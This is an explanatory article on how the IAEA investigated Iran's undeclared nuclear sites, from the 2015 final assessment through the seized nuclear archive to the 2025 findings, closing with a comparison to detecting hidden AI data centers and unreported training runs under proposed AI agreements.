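# Iran's Undeclared Nuclear Sites, the Nuclear Archive and the Detection of Secret AI Projects

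## What did inspectors know about Iran's secret weapons work by 2015?

Iran's undeclared nuclear sites are places where Iran held nuclear material, or did related work, without reporting it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs. The IAEA spent more than a decade investigating Iran's past work, mainly the AMAD Plan, an organized nuclear weapons effort that Iran halted in late 2003. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors closed the inquiry in December 2015. In 2018 Israel removed a store of Iranian documents on the weapons work, known as the nuclear archive, from a Tehran warehouse. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Inspectors for an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would face a similar problem, because they would have to find data centers or training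 runs that a state had chosen not to report.

### Declared and undeclared material

Iran's safeguards agreement, the treaty that gives inspectors their basic rights, has been in force since May 1974. Under the agreement, Iran declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), by then Iran had declared 15 nuclear facilities and nine smaller locations in hospitals.

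The agreement obliges the IAEA to verify that the declaration is correct, meaning that no declared material has been diverted, and complete, meaning that the state has no undeclared nuclear activities. Inspectors can count declared material against a list and estimate the error in their count. For undeclared material, they have to search a whole country without a list, and finding nothing in one building proves little about the buildings they haven't visited. In 2011 the IAEA could still verify that Iran had not diverted declared material, but it told the Board that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material.

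At the end of 1993 the IAEA began working to improve its ability to find undeclared nuclear work. Existing agreements allowed some new measures, including satellite imagery and environmental sampling, in which inspectors swipe surfaces or take soil to look for microscopic particles of nuclear material. Other measures needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol provides. A state that accepts this optional addition to its agreement must provide information about, and access to, every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and any other location where nuclear material may be present. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it, without ratifying it, until February 2006. It applied the protocol again from January 2016 to February 2021. Inspectors therefore lacked the protocol's additional rights for most of their inquiry into Iran's past nuclear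 work.

Inspectors also had reason to doubt Iran's declarations. In 2003 and 2004 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments going back to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Iran had built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret, and declared them only after the IAEA had learned of them from others.

### The evidence and the Road-map

Most of what the IAEA knew about weapons work came from the intelligence services of its member states. One state supplied the core of this, a collection of more than a thousand pages known as the "alleged studies" documentation, which the agency learned of in 2005. It contained letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings on three subjects: high explosives, a process for making uranium salts, and the redesign of a missile's nose section to carry a new payload. More than ten states added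 procurement data, travel information and financial records. The IAEA contributed satellite images, published research and interviews, including one with a member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran enrichment technology.

From this information, the IAEA reconstructed how the work was organized. It began at the Physics Research Centre, founded in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. By the late 1990s or early 2000s, the centre's activities had passed to the AMAD Plan. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was the plan's executive officer, and an "Orchid Office" handled its administration. Project 5 was to provide uranium for a secret enrichment program, and Project 111 was to fit a spherical payload into the Shahab 3 missile. Most of the work took place in 2002 and 2003. Late in 2003 senior officials ordered a halt, after which staff wrote up their results and then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces.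 By 2011, inspectors therefore had information that Iran had kept thorough records, years before anyone outside Iran saw the archive. Fakhrizadeh later led successor bodies, which resumed some of the work.

Iran answered in 2008 with a 117-page rebuttal. It acknowledged some of the names, places and organizations but called the documents forged, and noted that electronic files are easy to fabricate. The IAEA replied that a collection this large and technically intricate was unlikely to be a forgery. Inspectors made a more direct check only in October 2015, when they visited two workshops that the documents had named as makers of missile parts and found that their features and capabilities matched the descriptions. This showed that whoever wrote the documents knew the workshops, but it could not establish what the workshops had made in 2003.

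Ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 produced nothing. A new framework in November 2013 included three practical steps on weapons work, of which Iran had completed one by July 2015. The deadlock broke on 14 July 2015, when Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), together with the European Union, concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, which limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. On the same day Iran signed the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015). Under the Road-map, Iran would submit written explanations by 15 August, all meetings and visits would end by 15 October, and the Director General, Yukiya Amano, would deliver a final assessment by 15 December. In the JCPOA the six powers undertook to put a resolution before the Board after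 that, "with a view to closing the issue", though neither text required Iran's answers to be satisfactory.

### The assessment of December 2015

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) covered the twelve areas of concern listed in the annex to the 2011 report. For each area, staff compared the earlier indicators with newer information, asked Iran questions on 8 September, and discussed the replies at technical meetings on seven days in September and October. They then considered how consistent all the information was over time.

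| Area of concern | IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Program management | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-relevant work |
| Procurement | No information on relevant attempts after 2007; nothing new since 2011 |
| Nuclear material | No indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran declared retrospectively |
| Nuclear components | No indications of work directly traceable to the smuggling network's design information |
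| Detonators | Characteristics relevant to a nuclear device; civilian and conventional uses are growing |
| Setting off the explosive charge | Technology relevant to a nuclear device and to a few alternatives |
| Explosive compression tests | Evidence does not support Iran's account of the building at Parchin |
| Computer modeling | Iran modeled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 |
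| Neutron source | No overall conclusion; one indicator weaker than first thought |
| Preparing a nuclear test | Nothing new since 2011 |
| Fitting a warhead to a missile | Two workshops exist as described; nothing else new |
| Fuzing, arming and firing | Nothing new since 2011 |

In the bluntest of its twelve findings, the IAEA stated as fact that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. Its finding on detonators is more typical. Iran said it had developed them to prevent accidents with conventional explosives, and listed five such accidents. The IAEA found that these did not match the timing of the detonator program and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. The IAEA did not accept Iran's explanation, but it had no proof that the detonators were developed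 for a nuclear explosive device, so it described only what they could be used for.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had conducted a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some activities outside any coordinated effort afterwards. It found that none of this went beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain technical skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. In its August 2015 submission, Iran denied that any coordinated weapons program had existed, and specifically that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had existed. In the same months, it confirmed a significant proportion of what the IAEA knew about the organizations involved.

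Amano told the Board that the assessment gave "clear answers" on whether Iran had done weapons-relevant work and whether it was still doing so, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. The answer to the first question was clear, but on the second the agency reported only an absence of indications, which is weaker than a "no". Gary Samore observed that week, in Allison, Bunn and colleagues' *Belfer Experts Comment on New IAEA report on Iran's nuclear program*, that this absence meant either that the work had stopped or that nobody was detecting it any longer. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program* that the agency might also hold information that had not yet passed its vetting, or that Iran might have become better at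 keeping secrets.

### Parchin

The strongest physical evidence should have come from one building at Parchin, a large military complex. Designers of an implosion bomb test whether their explosives will squeeze the core evenly, using a stand-in core made of another dense metal, such as tungsten. Member states told the IAEA that Iran had installed a large steel-like cylinder at Parchin in 2000 for such tests and then put up a building around it.

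The design was meant to contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives. The agency could match it to publications by a foreign weapons expert who had worked in Iran.

Inspectors had already visited Parchin twice in 2005, while Iran was applying the Additional Protocol. They found nothing relevant, but they had chosen their areas of interest from the satellite images available at the time, and none of those areas included this building.

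In February 2012 the IAEA asked for access to the right location. Satellite images then showed Iran shrouding the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and removing part of its roof, while large amounts of liquid ran from it. Iran also demolished five other buildings or structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area. By November 2014 the work on the walls appeared to have stopped, and the IAEA (2014) judged that this work had probably made verification even harder.

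The IAEA gained access to Parchin in September 2015, three years and seven months after requesting it, under an unusual arrangement in which Iranian staff took the swipe samples themselves. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, they did so under the direction of inspectors who were not physically present. Critics objected that Iran was investigating itself. Tero Varjoranta, the IAEA's head of safeguards, replied that cameras and GPS had tracked the sampling, that the agency had agreed to the sampling points, and that it had let states take their own samples more than 40 times before (Los Angeles Times, *UN agency*, 2015). Amano also vouched for the integrity of the process.

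When Amano and Varjoranta walked through the building on 20 September, they saw no chamber, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no explosive compounds or precursors of the kind that long-term storage would leave, and the IAEA counted this against Iran's account. This inference is weak on its own, since three years of rebuilding could also have removed such traces, but satellite evidence supported it. After Iran contested that evidence with an aerial photograph, the agency bought new images, which again pointed to a large cylindrical object at the spot in the summer of 2000.

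The samples also held two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The IAEA reported them in a footnote and judged that two particles were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. Parchin is a poor test of whether a state can erase every sign of nuclear material from a place where it was used, which the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favors negotiated limits on weapons, has argued no state can be confident of doing. If the experiments used tungsten inside a sealed chamber, there may never have been much uranium to find, and the most important evidence was a piece of equipment that Iran could have removed. The IAEA did not conclude that the tests had taken place, but it found that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

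### Two negative findings about uranium

The IAEA's assessment of nuclear material was more favorable to Iran. The agency had found no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle, beyond activities that Iran had declared after the fact. It judged that the Gchine mine, once a suspected source of secret uranium, could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006, and that the process for making uranium salts in the "alleged studies" was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared program. This evidence makes a large hidden supply chain less likely, but it does not rule out a small stock of uranium, or one taken from material that Iran already had.

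Member states had reported that the AMAD Plan had kilogram quantities of natural uranium metal available but had not used them. The IAEA's other finding was that any such quantity would have been "within the uncertainties" of material accountancy, which compares recorded amounts with measured ones.

This sentence referred to a discrepancy at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran had experimented with making uranium metal between 1995 and 2002. In August 2011 inspectors measured the leftover metal and waste and found 19.8 kg (7.3 percent) less than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared. Arab News reported in 2012 that when inspectors asked for the records and the staff, Iran replied that it no longer had the documents and that the people were no longer available. Iran suggested that the waste held more uranium than the inspectors had measured, and offered to process all of it to extract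 the metal. The IAEA re-evaluated the figures in 2014, and its final assessment described the gap as a possible discrepancy of several kilograms, within measurement uncertainty.

Such a statement can settle little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the combined standard error of the two figures is σ, and an accountant ignores gaps smaller than 2σ. A gap of 19.8 kg would pass only if σ were at least about 10 kg, or nearly 4 percent of the stock. That would be a very large error for clean metal but a believable one for drums of mixed waste. With an error of that size, the measurements are consistent with any loss from zero to nearly 40 kg. The IAEA published no error figure, so outsiders could not check how large an error it had allowed.

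Butt (2014) argued in *The Case of the "Missing" 19.8 kg of Iranian Uranium* that the IAEA should never have raised the matter. He argued that none of the material could have gone missing because it had been under IAEA seal since 2003, and that uranium in sealed waste is notoriously hard to measure. He added that 19.8 kg is only 0.2 percent of the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity", its benchmark for concern about a bomb. He was right about the measurement problem, but the seal covers only the years after 2003, and Iran did most of the AMAD Plan's work in 2002 and 2003. The benchmark helps judge whether a state has enough uranium for a weapon, but a few kilograms could be ample for experiments. The IAEA later reopened the question of this uranium, after the archive came to light.

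### Closing the file

On 15 December 2015 the Board unanimously adopted a resolution drafted by the six powers. In the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), the Board noted that all the activities in the Road-map had taken place on schedule and, on that ground, stated that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The resolution did not find that Iran had answered the questions.

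Critics thought the outcome had been fixed in advance. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work*, noted that two weeks before the vote, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had warned that Iran could not implement the JCPOA unless the file was closed. The six powers wanted the deal, so they had a strong motive to accept an incomplete report. William Tobey, another of the specialists writing with Allison and colleagues, argued that Iran's declaration was neither complete nor correct and that the deal gave Iran "a pass". He wrote that without a full account of past work, nobody could be confident of noticing if it resumed, and he asked where the Parchin chamber was. Three analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security said the investigation could not be considered concluded, let alone closed, according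 to The Algemeiner's *Atomic Agency Report on Military Dimensions of Iran Nuclear Program Inconclusive* (2015).

Defenders of the decision conceded much of this. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran's Nuclear Past, Not its Future* (2015) called Iran's poor cooperation unfortunate but unsurprising, since Iran was never going to confess to a program it had denied for decades. It argued that holding out for a confession would have put at risk an agreement that gave inspectors access to undeclared places within a set time and banned certain weapons-related activities, even for claimed conventional purposes. The resolution also left the IAEA free to pursue new information, including about weapons work. This reply is convincing about the legal position, because the Board gave up none of the agency's powers. It is less convincing on Tobey's point about the baseline. Inspectors entered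 the JCPOA period with wider rights of access, but those rights were less useful without a full list of the places where the AMAD Plan had worked.

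## How did a seized archive and uranium traces expose the undeclared sites?

In early 2018, Israeli agents took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs from the nuclear archive in a Tehran warehouse, according to *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), a study by six Harvard researchers. Israel had invited the researchers to examine samples. Israeli officials told them that the seized material was about a fifth of the archive, and that Iran had collected and indexed the papers in 2015 and 2016, around the time the IAEA's Board was closing its inquiry.

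Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the seized files on 30 April 2018. Israel later gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The IAEA waited months for its copy because the files included warhead designs, and it first had to agree with Israel that only cleared staff from states with nuclear weapons would see them.

### What the archive added

Much of the archive confirmed what the IAEA had already concluded. Iran had stopped the large-scale work late in 2003, and it had practiced casting and machining bomb parts with tungsten instead of uranium, apparently to avoid leaving traces. The archive also held many photographs of the explosives chamber at Parchin, which inspectors had not found when they walked through the building in 2015.

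The new information concerned Iran's aims and progress. Arnold and colleagues wrote that the IAEA was wrong to conclude in 2015 that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and certain skills. By their account, Iran had approved and funded a plan to build five 10-kiloton warheads and carry out an underground test. One document indicated that a committee had approved the decision. It does not list the members, but the researchers wrote that they included Mohammad Khatami, who was president at the time, and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president. Iran had settled on a warhead design with help from more than a dozen foreign experts. It had also dug a tunnel at Parchin for making uranium components and bought the equipment, but had not installed it. Israel and the United States knew about the tunnel but did not realize it had a nuclear purpose.

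The researchers also learned that program leaders had planned the work that continued after 2003, dividing it into projects with a civilian cover story and projects that had to stay secret. The IAEA had found no coordinated effort in that period. However, Iran had hardly any centrifuges running in 2003, so it had almost no way to produce the material for a bomb.

### Is the archive genuine?

Iran denies that the archive is authentic. Its mission to the United Nations called the idea that Iran would leave such papers in "some random warehouse" laughably absurd. Israel had a motive to exaggerate, since Netanyahu used the documents to attack the JCPOA, and it chose which documents outsiders saw. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that they saw only selected items, had no authentication expert or Persian reader among them, and couldn't tell whether other files might have supported an innocent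 explanation. They still found the case for authenticity convincing because the documents were so detailed and fitted the public record so well.

The archive's fit with the public record is only limited evidence that it is authentic, because a forger could have read the same IAEA reports. A document is stronger evidence when it leads to something unpublished that inspectors can check on the ground. The IAEA made such checks in 2019 and 2020.

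### How the IAEA found the four places

The fullest account of the sites is the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a comprehensive assessment sent to its Board on 31 May. The table separates the leads from what inspectors found at the sites.

| Place | What led the IAEA there | When Iran cleared it | Samples taken | Uranium in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
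| Turquzabad, Tehran | Israel's public claim, then commercial satellite images | July 2018 to February 2019 | February 2019 | Natural, depleted and low-enriched |
| Varamin | Ground photographs matched to satellite images | January to May 2004 | September 2020 | Processed natural |
| "Marivan", near Abadeh | Ground photographs matched to satellite images | July 2019 to January 2021 | August 2020 | Depleted |
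| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | Public reports in 2003; in 2019, information about a uranium disc | December 2003 to March 2004 | None in this inquiry | None |

The IAEA does not say who supplied the photographs, but the Jerusalem Post reported that much of the evidence came from the archive. *The IAEA's Latest Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, adds that Iran's documents called Varamin the "Tehran site". The archive is therefore the likely source for Varamin and Marivan.

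The lead to Turquzabad seems to have come from separate intelligence. Netanyahu named the warehouse in a speech to the United Nations in September 2018, and Arnold and colleagues saw no other evidence about it. At first, the IAEA could not confirm the claim and did not raise it with Iran. In early November, satellite images began to show Iran scraping the ground there. The agency questioned Iran in January 2019 and sent inspectors in February.

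By 2015 the IAEA knew of a large explosive experiment at a place called Marivan, and the photographs later allowed it to locate the site. Analysts matched the outline of the mountains in the photographs to satellite images. Inspectors visited in August 2020, after Iran had at first refused access, and compared the photographs with the landscape and buildings. In 2022 Iran called the pictures of Marivan's bunkers fabricated, but the IAEA reported that May that they were consistent with satellite images and with what inspectors had seen. This confirms that the photographs show a real place but does not establish what Iran did there.

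### How environmental sampling works

Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, or take soil, and seal each sample in more than one bag to keep out other dust. In a clean laboratory, analysts transfer the dust to a small disc and search it for particles containing uranium. They analyze these particles one at a time because a cloth can pick up dust from several sources, which an average for the whole cloth would blend together. In a common method, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the particle and a mass spectrometer sorts them by weight. This gives the proportions of the uranium isotopes, which are forms of the element that differ in weight.

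The isotopes show part of the material's history. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. A particle with more uranium-235 than this is enriched uranium, and one with less is depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature and forms inside reactors, so its presence means at least some of the uranium came from reactor fuel.

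When a particle's uranium isotopes are in their natural proportions, analysts examine its chemistry. Ore contains many other minerals, whereas a conversion plant produces purified compounds, some containing fluorine. The IAEA calls uranium that people have processed "anthropogenic", even if its isotopic proportions are still natural.

Cleaning seldom removes every trace of uranium. By a rough calculation, a particle of uranium oxide one micrometer across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but holds some ten billion uranium atoms. If one gram of oxide, or about 200 billion such particles, settled as dust in a building and a crew removed 99.9999 percent of it, about 200,000 particles would remain in cracks, drains and soil. Iran demolished most of Varamin in 2004, but inspectors found processed uranium there 16 years later.

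The method can fail if a state removes the surfaces that inspectors would sample. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran demolished every building and levelled the ground before inspectors first arrived in June 2004. It also refused them access to the rubble, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The IAEA later judged that another visit would have no value. Isotopes also do not show who brought a particle to a place, and Iran's main defense depends on this.

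### What the IAEA concluded in 2025

The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. Less than two weeks later, its Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

**Varamin.** The IAEA assessed that Varamin was a pilot plant where Iran processed uranium ore and converted it into uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003. The plant may also have made small amounts of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. The ore came from the Gchine mine near Bandar Abbas. When Iran closed the plant, its operators packed the equipment into 13 containers and classed five of them as "essential", including one with small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. Swipe samples can't provide such details,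 so they must come mainly from documents that the IAEA has not published. The samples support the central claim that somebody processed uranium there.

The containers from Varamin eventually went to **Turquzabad**, an open-air store where Iran kept, from 2009 to 2018, nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. The IAEA assessed that in 2018 Iran dismantled some of the containers and moved others intact to a place the agency has not identified.

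Some of the natural uranium particles at Turquzabad matched uranium metal made in the 1990s at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. The laboratory had made the metal almost entirely from a compound that Iran had imported from one foreign supplier. That compound contained a characteristic proportion of uranium-234 and a known proportion of uranium-236, which the supplier's export papers recorded. The particles had matching proportions of both isotopes, so the store had held material from the laboratory as well as from Varamin. The low-enriched particles, some with as much as 18 percent uranium-235, matched material from neither place, and the IAEA has no assessment of where they came from. In 2022 it had noted that the altered particles known by then resembled contamination on imported centrifuge parts.

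According to the IAEA's 2022 report, Iran had ten discs of natural uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian, weighing about 10 kg in total. In 2003 it drilled at least one of them into flakes, which it then treated chemically. The IAEA had been unable to reach an overall conclusion about work on neutron sources in 2015, but by 2025 it had concluded that the product of this processing was a neutron source. This is a small component at the center of a bomb that starts the chain reaction by releasing neutrons when the shock wave of the implosion hits it. Iran tested such sources in scaled-down implosion devices on 15 February and 3 July 2003.

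The agency traced the metal to the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory by comparing a chemical analysis in its documents with one Iran supplied in 2003. The metal was useful for experiments, but ten kilograms of natural uranium contain only about 70 grams of uranium-235, too little for a weapon.

Iran carried out several explosive tests at **Marivan** in 2003, four of them with a full-size hemispherical implosion system. On 15 April it tested blast shielding for a neutron detector to prepare for experiments with a neutron source. The IAEA does not know whether those experiments took place.

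The depleted uranium particles at Marivan are weak evidence. Iran attributed them to a mine that an organization from another member state had once run in the area. That state replied in 2021 that nothing in Iran's account connected its work to the particles. In 2023 the IAEA nevertheless accepted the explanation as "possible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. When the agency concluded in 2025 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three sites, it left Marivan out.

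Albright and colleagues argued that the IAEA should have gone further. They count about 15 other major AMAD sites in the archive, including the Fordow enrichment plant, which they say began as part of the AMAD Plan.

### "No longer outstanding"

The IAEA told the Board in 2022 that the Lavisan-Shian issue was "no longer outstanding at this stage", and it said the same about Marivan in 2023. The phrase describes the state of the inquiry. The IAEA's February 2025 report explained that the agency expected nothing from further efforts on Lavisan-Shian because Iran had given so little information, the site was gone and nearly two decades had passed. The agency had searched the declared stock at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory for the drilled disc without finding it, but could not rule out that Iran had melted and recast it.

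In May 2025 the IAEA stated that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved". It still held that Iran had used undeclared uranium at Lavisan-Shian and had planned to use some at Marivan. Inspectors need a category like this, because otherwise a state could keep a file open forever by refusing to answer. But "no longer outstanding" is easy to misread as an acquittal, and Iran has treated it as one.

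### Iran's reply

Iran answered within days in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), denying any undeclared material or activities, past or present. It argued that the Board had closed these questions in 2015, and that the IAEA's main conclusions rested on fabricated documents from Israel, a hostile state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument about 2015 fails because that year's resolution left the agency free to follow up new information. The complaint about sources has more force, since outsiders cannot examine the documents.

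Iran's main explanation for the contamination at Varamin and Turquzabad is sabotage. On 28 May 2025 it told the IAEA that a secret network of Iranians, working with nationals of at least three other countries, might have planted the contamination. Its evidence consisted of official Iranian documents, Western media reports and printouts of two emails. The IAEA judged this insufficient. It pointed out that Turquzabad had security cameras but Iran had no footage of saboteurs. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech, but the agency said published photographs, some from Iranian media, showed them there earlier. Iran denies that such photographs exist.

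A saboteur with access to Turquzabad could in principle have scattered uranium dust there, but would have needed uranium with the laboratory's particular signature, several other kinds of uranium, and enough material to contaminate the site heavily and widely. Sabotage would also not explain why Iran began clearing the store in July 2018, two months before anyone had publicly named it.

Iran's more ordinary explanations fared little better where the agency could test them:

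- **Scrap at Turquzabad.** Iran suggested that a used item from a declared plant had reached the store by way of the uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. The IAEA took samples at both plants and found that the particles at Turquzabad lacked key impurities that are common at Bandar Abbas.
- **Sodium sulfate at Varamin.** Iran said that the site had produced this salt until 2004. Neither the samples nor satellite images supported the claim. Iran replied that a failure to find traces does not prove that production never happened, which is true, but it would not explain the uranium either.
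- **Bomb disposal at Marivan.** Iran said that the bunkers had sheltered crews who were destroying old munitions. The IAEA answered that on a large open range, crews can simply stand further away.
- **Scavengers at Marivan.** Iran blamed people looking for scrap metal for the demolition of the support buildings. The demolition began immediately after the IAEA had told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad.

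Iran had reason to complain about procedure on some points. It said the IAEA had never asked it about the uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin and had not told it about the matching signature at Turquzabad. The agency said it had told Iran about the match, but conceded that it had done so only recently and that Iran might need more time to reply.

The IAEA and Iran also clashed over espionage. The agency reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential IAEA documents, an accusation Iran called slander. In 2019, Israeli officials had told Arnold and colleagues that the archive contained similar evidence, including signs that Iran sometimes knew in advance what inspectors would ask and which sites they would ask to visit.

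### The two negative findings of 2015

Varamin contradicts the IAEA's finding of no indications of a further undeclared fuel cycle, but only for the early stages. The plant was small, and the IAEA has no information that Iran built the full-scale successor it had planned. The agency's earlier judgment that the Gchine mine could not have produced a substantial amount of uranium before 2006 may still be right, since a pilot plant needs little ore. Arnold and colleagues judged in 2019 that intelligence services and inspectors had together uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce material for a bomb. Varamin is an exception, but it would not have given Iran enough uranium for a bomb.

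The other negative finding was that any missing uranium metal lay within the uncertainties of material accountancy. The IAEA completely reversed that finding after Iran decided to dissolve the laboratory's old metal and waste. In March 2022, at Iran's conversion plant in Isfahan, inspectors watched Iran dissolve what it had declared as 302.7 kg of uranium. The agency could measure uranium much more accurately in a liquid than in drums of mixed waste, where it had previously had to estimate the amount from the outside.

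The solution contained less uranium-236 than it should have because natural uranium from another source, which had none, had diluted the laboratory's material. The size of the drop showed by how much. If *f* is the normal proportion of uranium-236 in the laboratory's material and *g* is the proportion in the mixture, the laboratory's share of the mixture is *g*/*f*. In an invented example, if the tank held 300 kg of uranium and the proportion was 5 percent below normal, 285 kg came from the laboratory and 15 kg from somewhere else. Iran said that the tank had already contained some uranium from earlier use, as often happened at the plant. This may well be true, but it would not make up for the shortage, because the laboratory's waste would then have contained less uranium than Iran declared.

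The seals on the waste, which Butt had cited in 2014 as proof that nothing could be missing, became evidence against Iran. They meant that nobody could have removed uranium after 2003, so the error had to lie in Iran's original declaration. Iran still argues that the seals rule out any imbalance. It submitted corrected accounts in February 2024 but withdrew them that October.

The IAEA has not published the size of the gap. It says only that the gap is far larger than measurement error could explain, and that it implies Iran had more uranium metal than the 10 kg at Lavisan-Shian. The agency cannot tell whether Iran used this metal up, mixed it into declared stocks or still has it, and has since become less likely to find out. In February 2026, after the attacks on its nuclear facilities, Iran told the IAEA (2026) that normal inspections had become "legally untenable".

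## Could a hidden data center or a secret training run be found in the same way?

At Varamin and Marivan, the IAEA matched photographs to satellite images, visited the places and found uranium particles. At the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, it compared Iran's accounts with its own measurements and found uranium missing. Under several proposed AI agreements, inspectors would instead look for unauthorized training runs. In training, a developer runs a vast number of calculations on specialized chips to produce a model. The agreements would set a compute threshold, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), above which training is illegal or needs permission.

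A state could break such a limit by using a data center that inspectors do not know about, or by using chips they do know about and leaving the training run out of its reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats these as separate problems because finding a building and establishing what its computers did require different tools. The IAEA faced both problems in Iran. Inspectors did not know about Varamin, while the missing uranium metal came from a laboratory they already visited.

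### Satellite images

AI chips give off so much heat that most modern AI data centers have cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that maps these sites from public sources, looks for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this combination distinguishes a data center from a warehouse or a factory. Epoch counts and measures the cooling fans to estimate the site's power, then uses that figure to estimate its computing capacity. It states capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

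In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data center must be to look like any other building. They assume that each H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
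| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets sharply worse for smaller sites. If a state is hiding its sites, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although those near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

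The evidence for the 10 MW line is thin and comes mainly from one image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites cannot be detected, since a classifier that finds half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Even a classifier that finds every large site will also produce false alarms when used to search a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false leads in a country with a million large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

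Cooling equipment is evidence of how much power a site uses, but the amount of computing per megawatt varies. Epoch AI estimates that 10 MW of power for computers supports about 11,800 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply about 4,800 at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which has less efficient chips. As chips improve, a data center that is just as hard to spot will be able to train a larger model.

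Epoch's map is a broader test of what outsiders can find. In November 2025 it covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch looks for the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

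However, Epoch depends on information that a state breaking an agreement would withhold. It learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, and often finds the details in building permits. In Mississippi, it had read that Amazon was building in Madison County before it searched images of the county. It then noticed cleared land and matched the new buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. The IAEA likewise needed photographs to find Marivan, and satellite images alone had led it to the wrong parts of Parchin.

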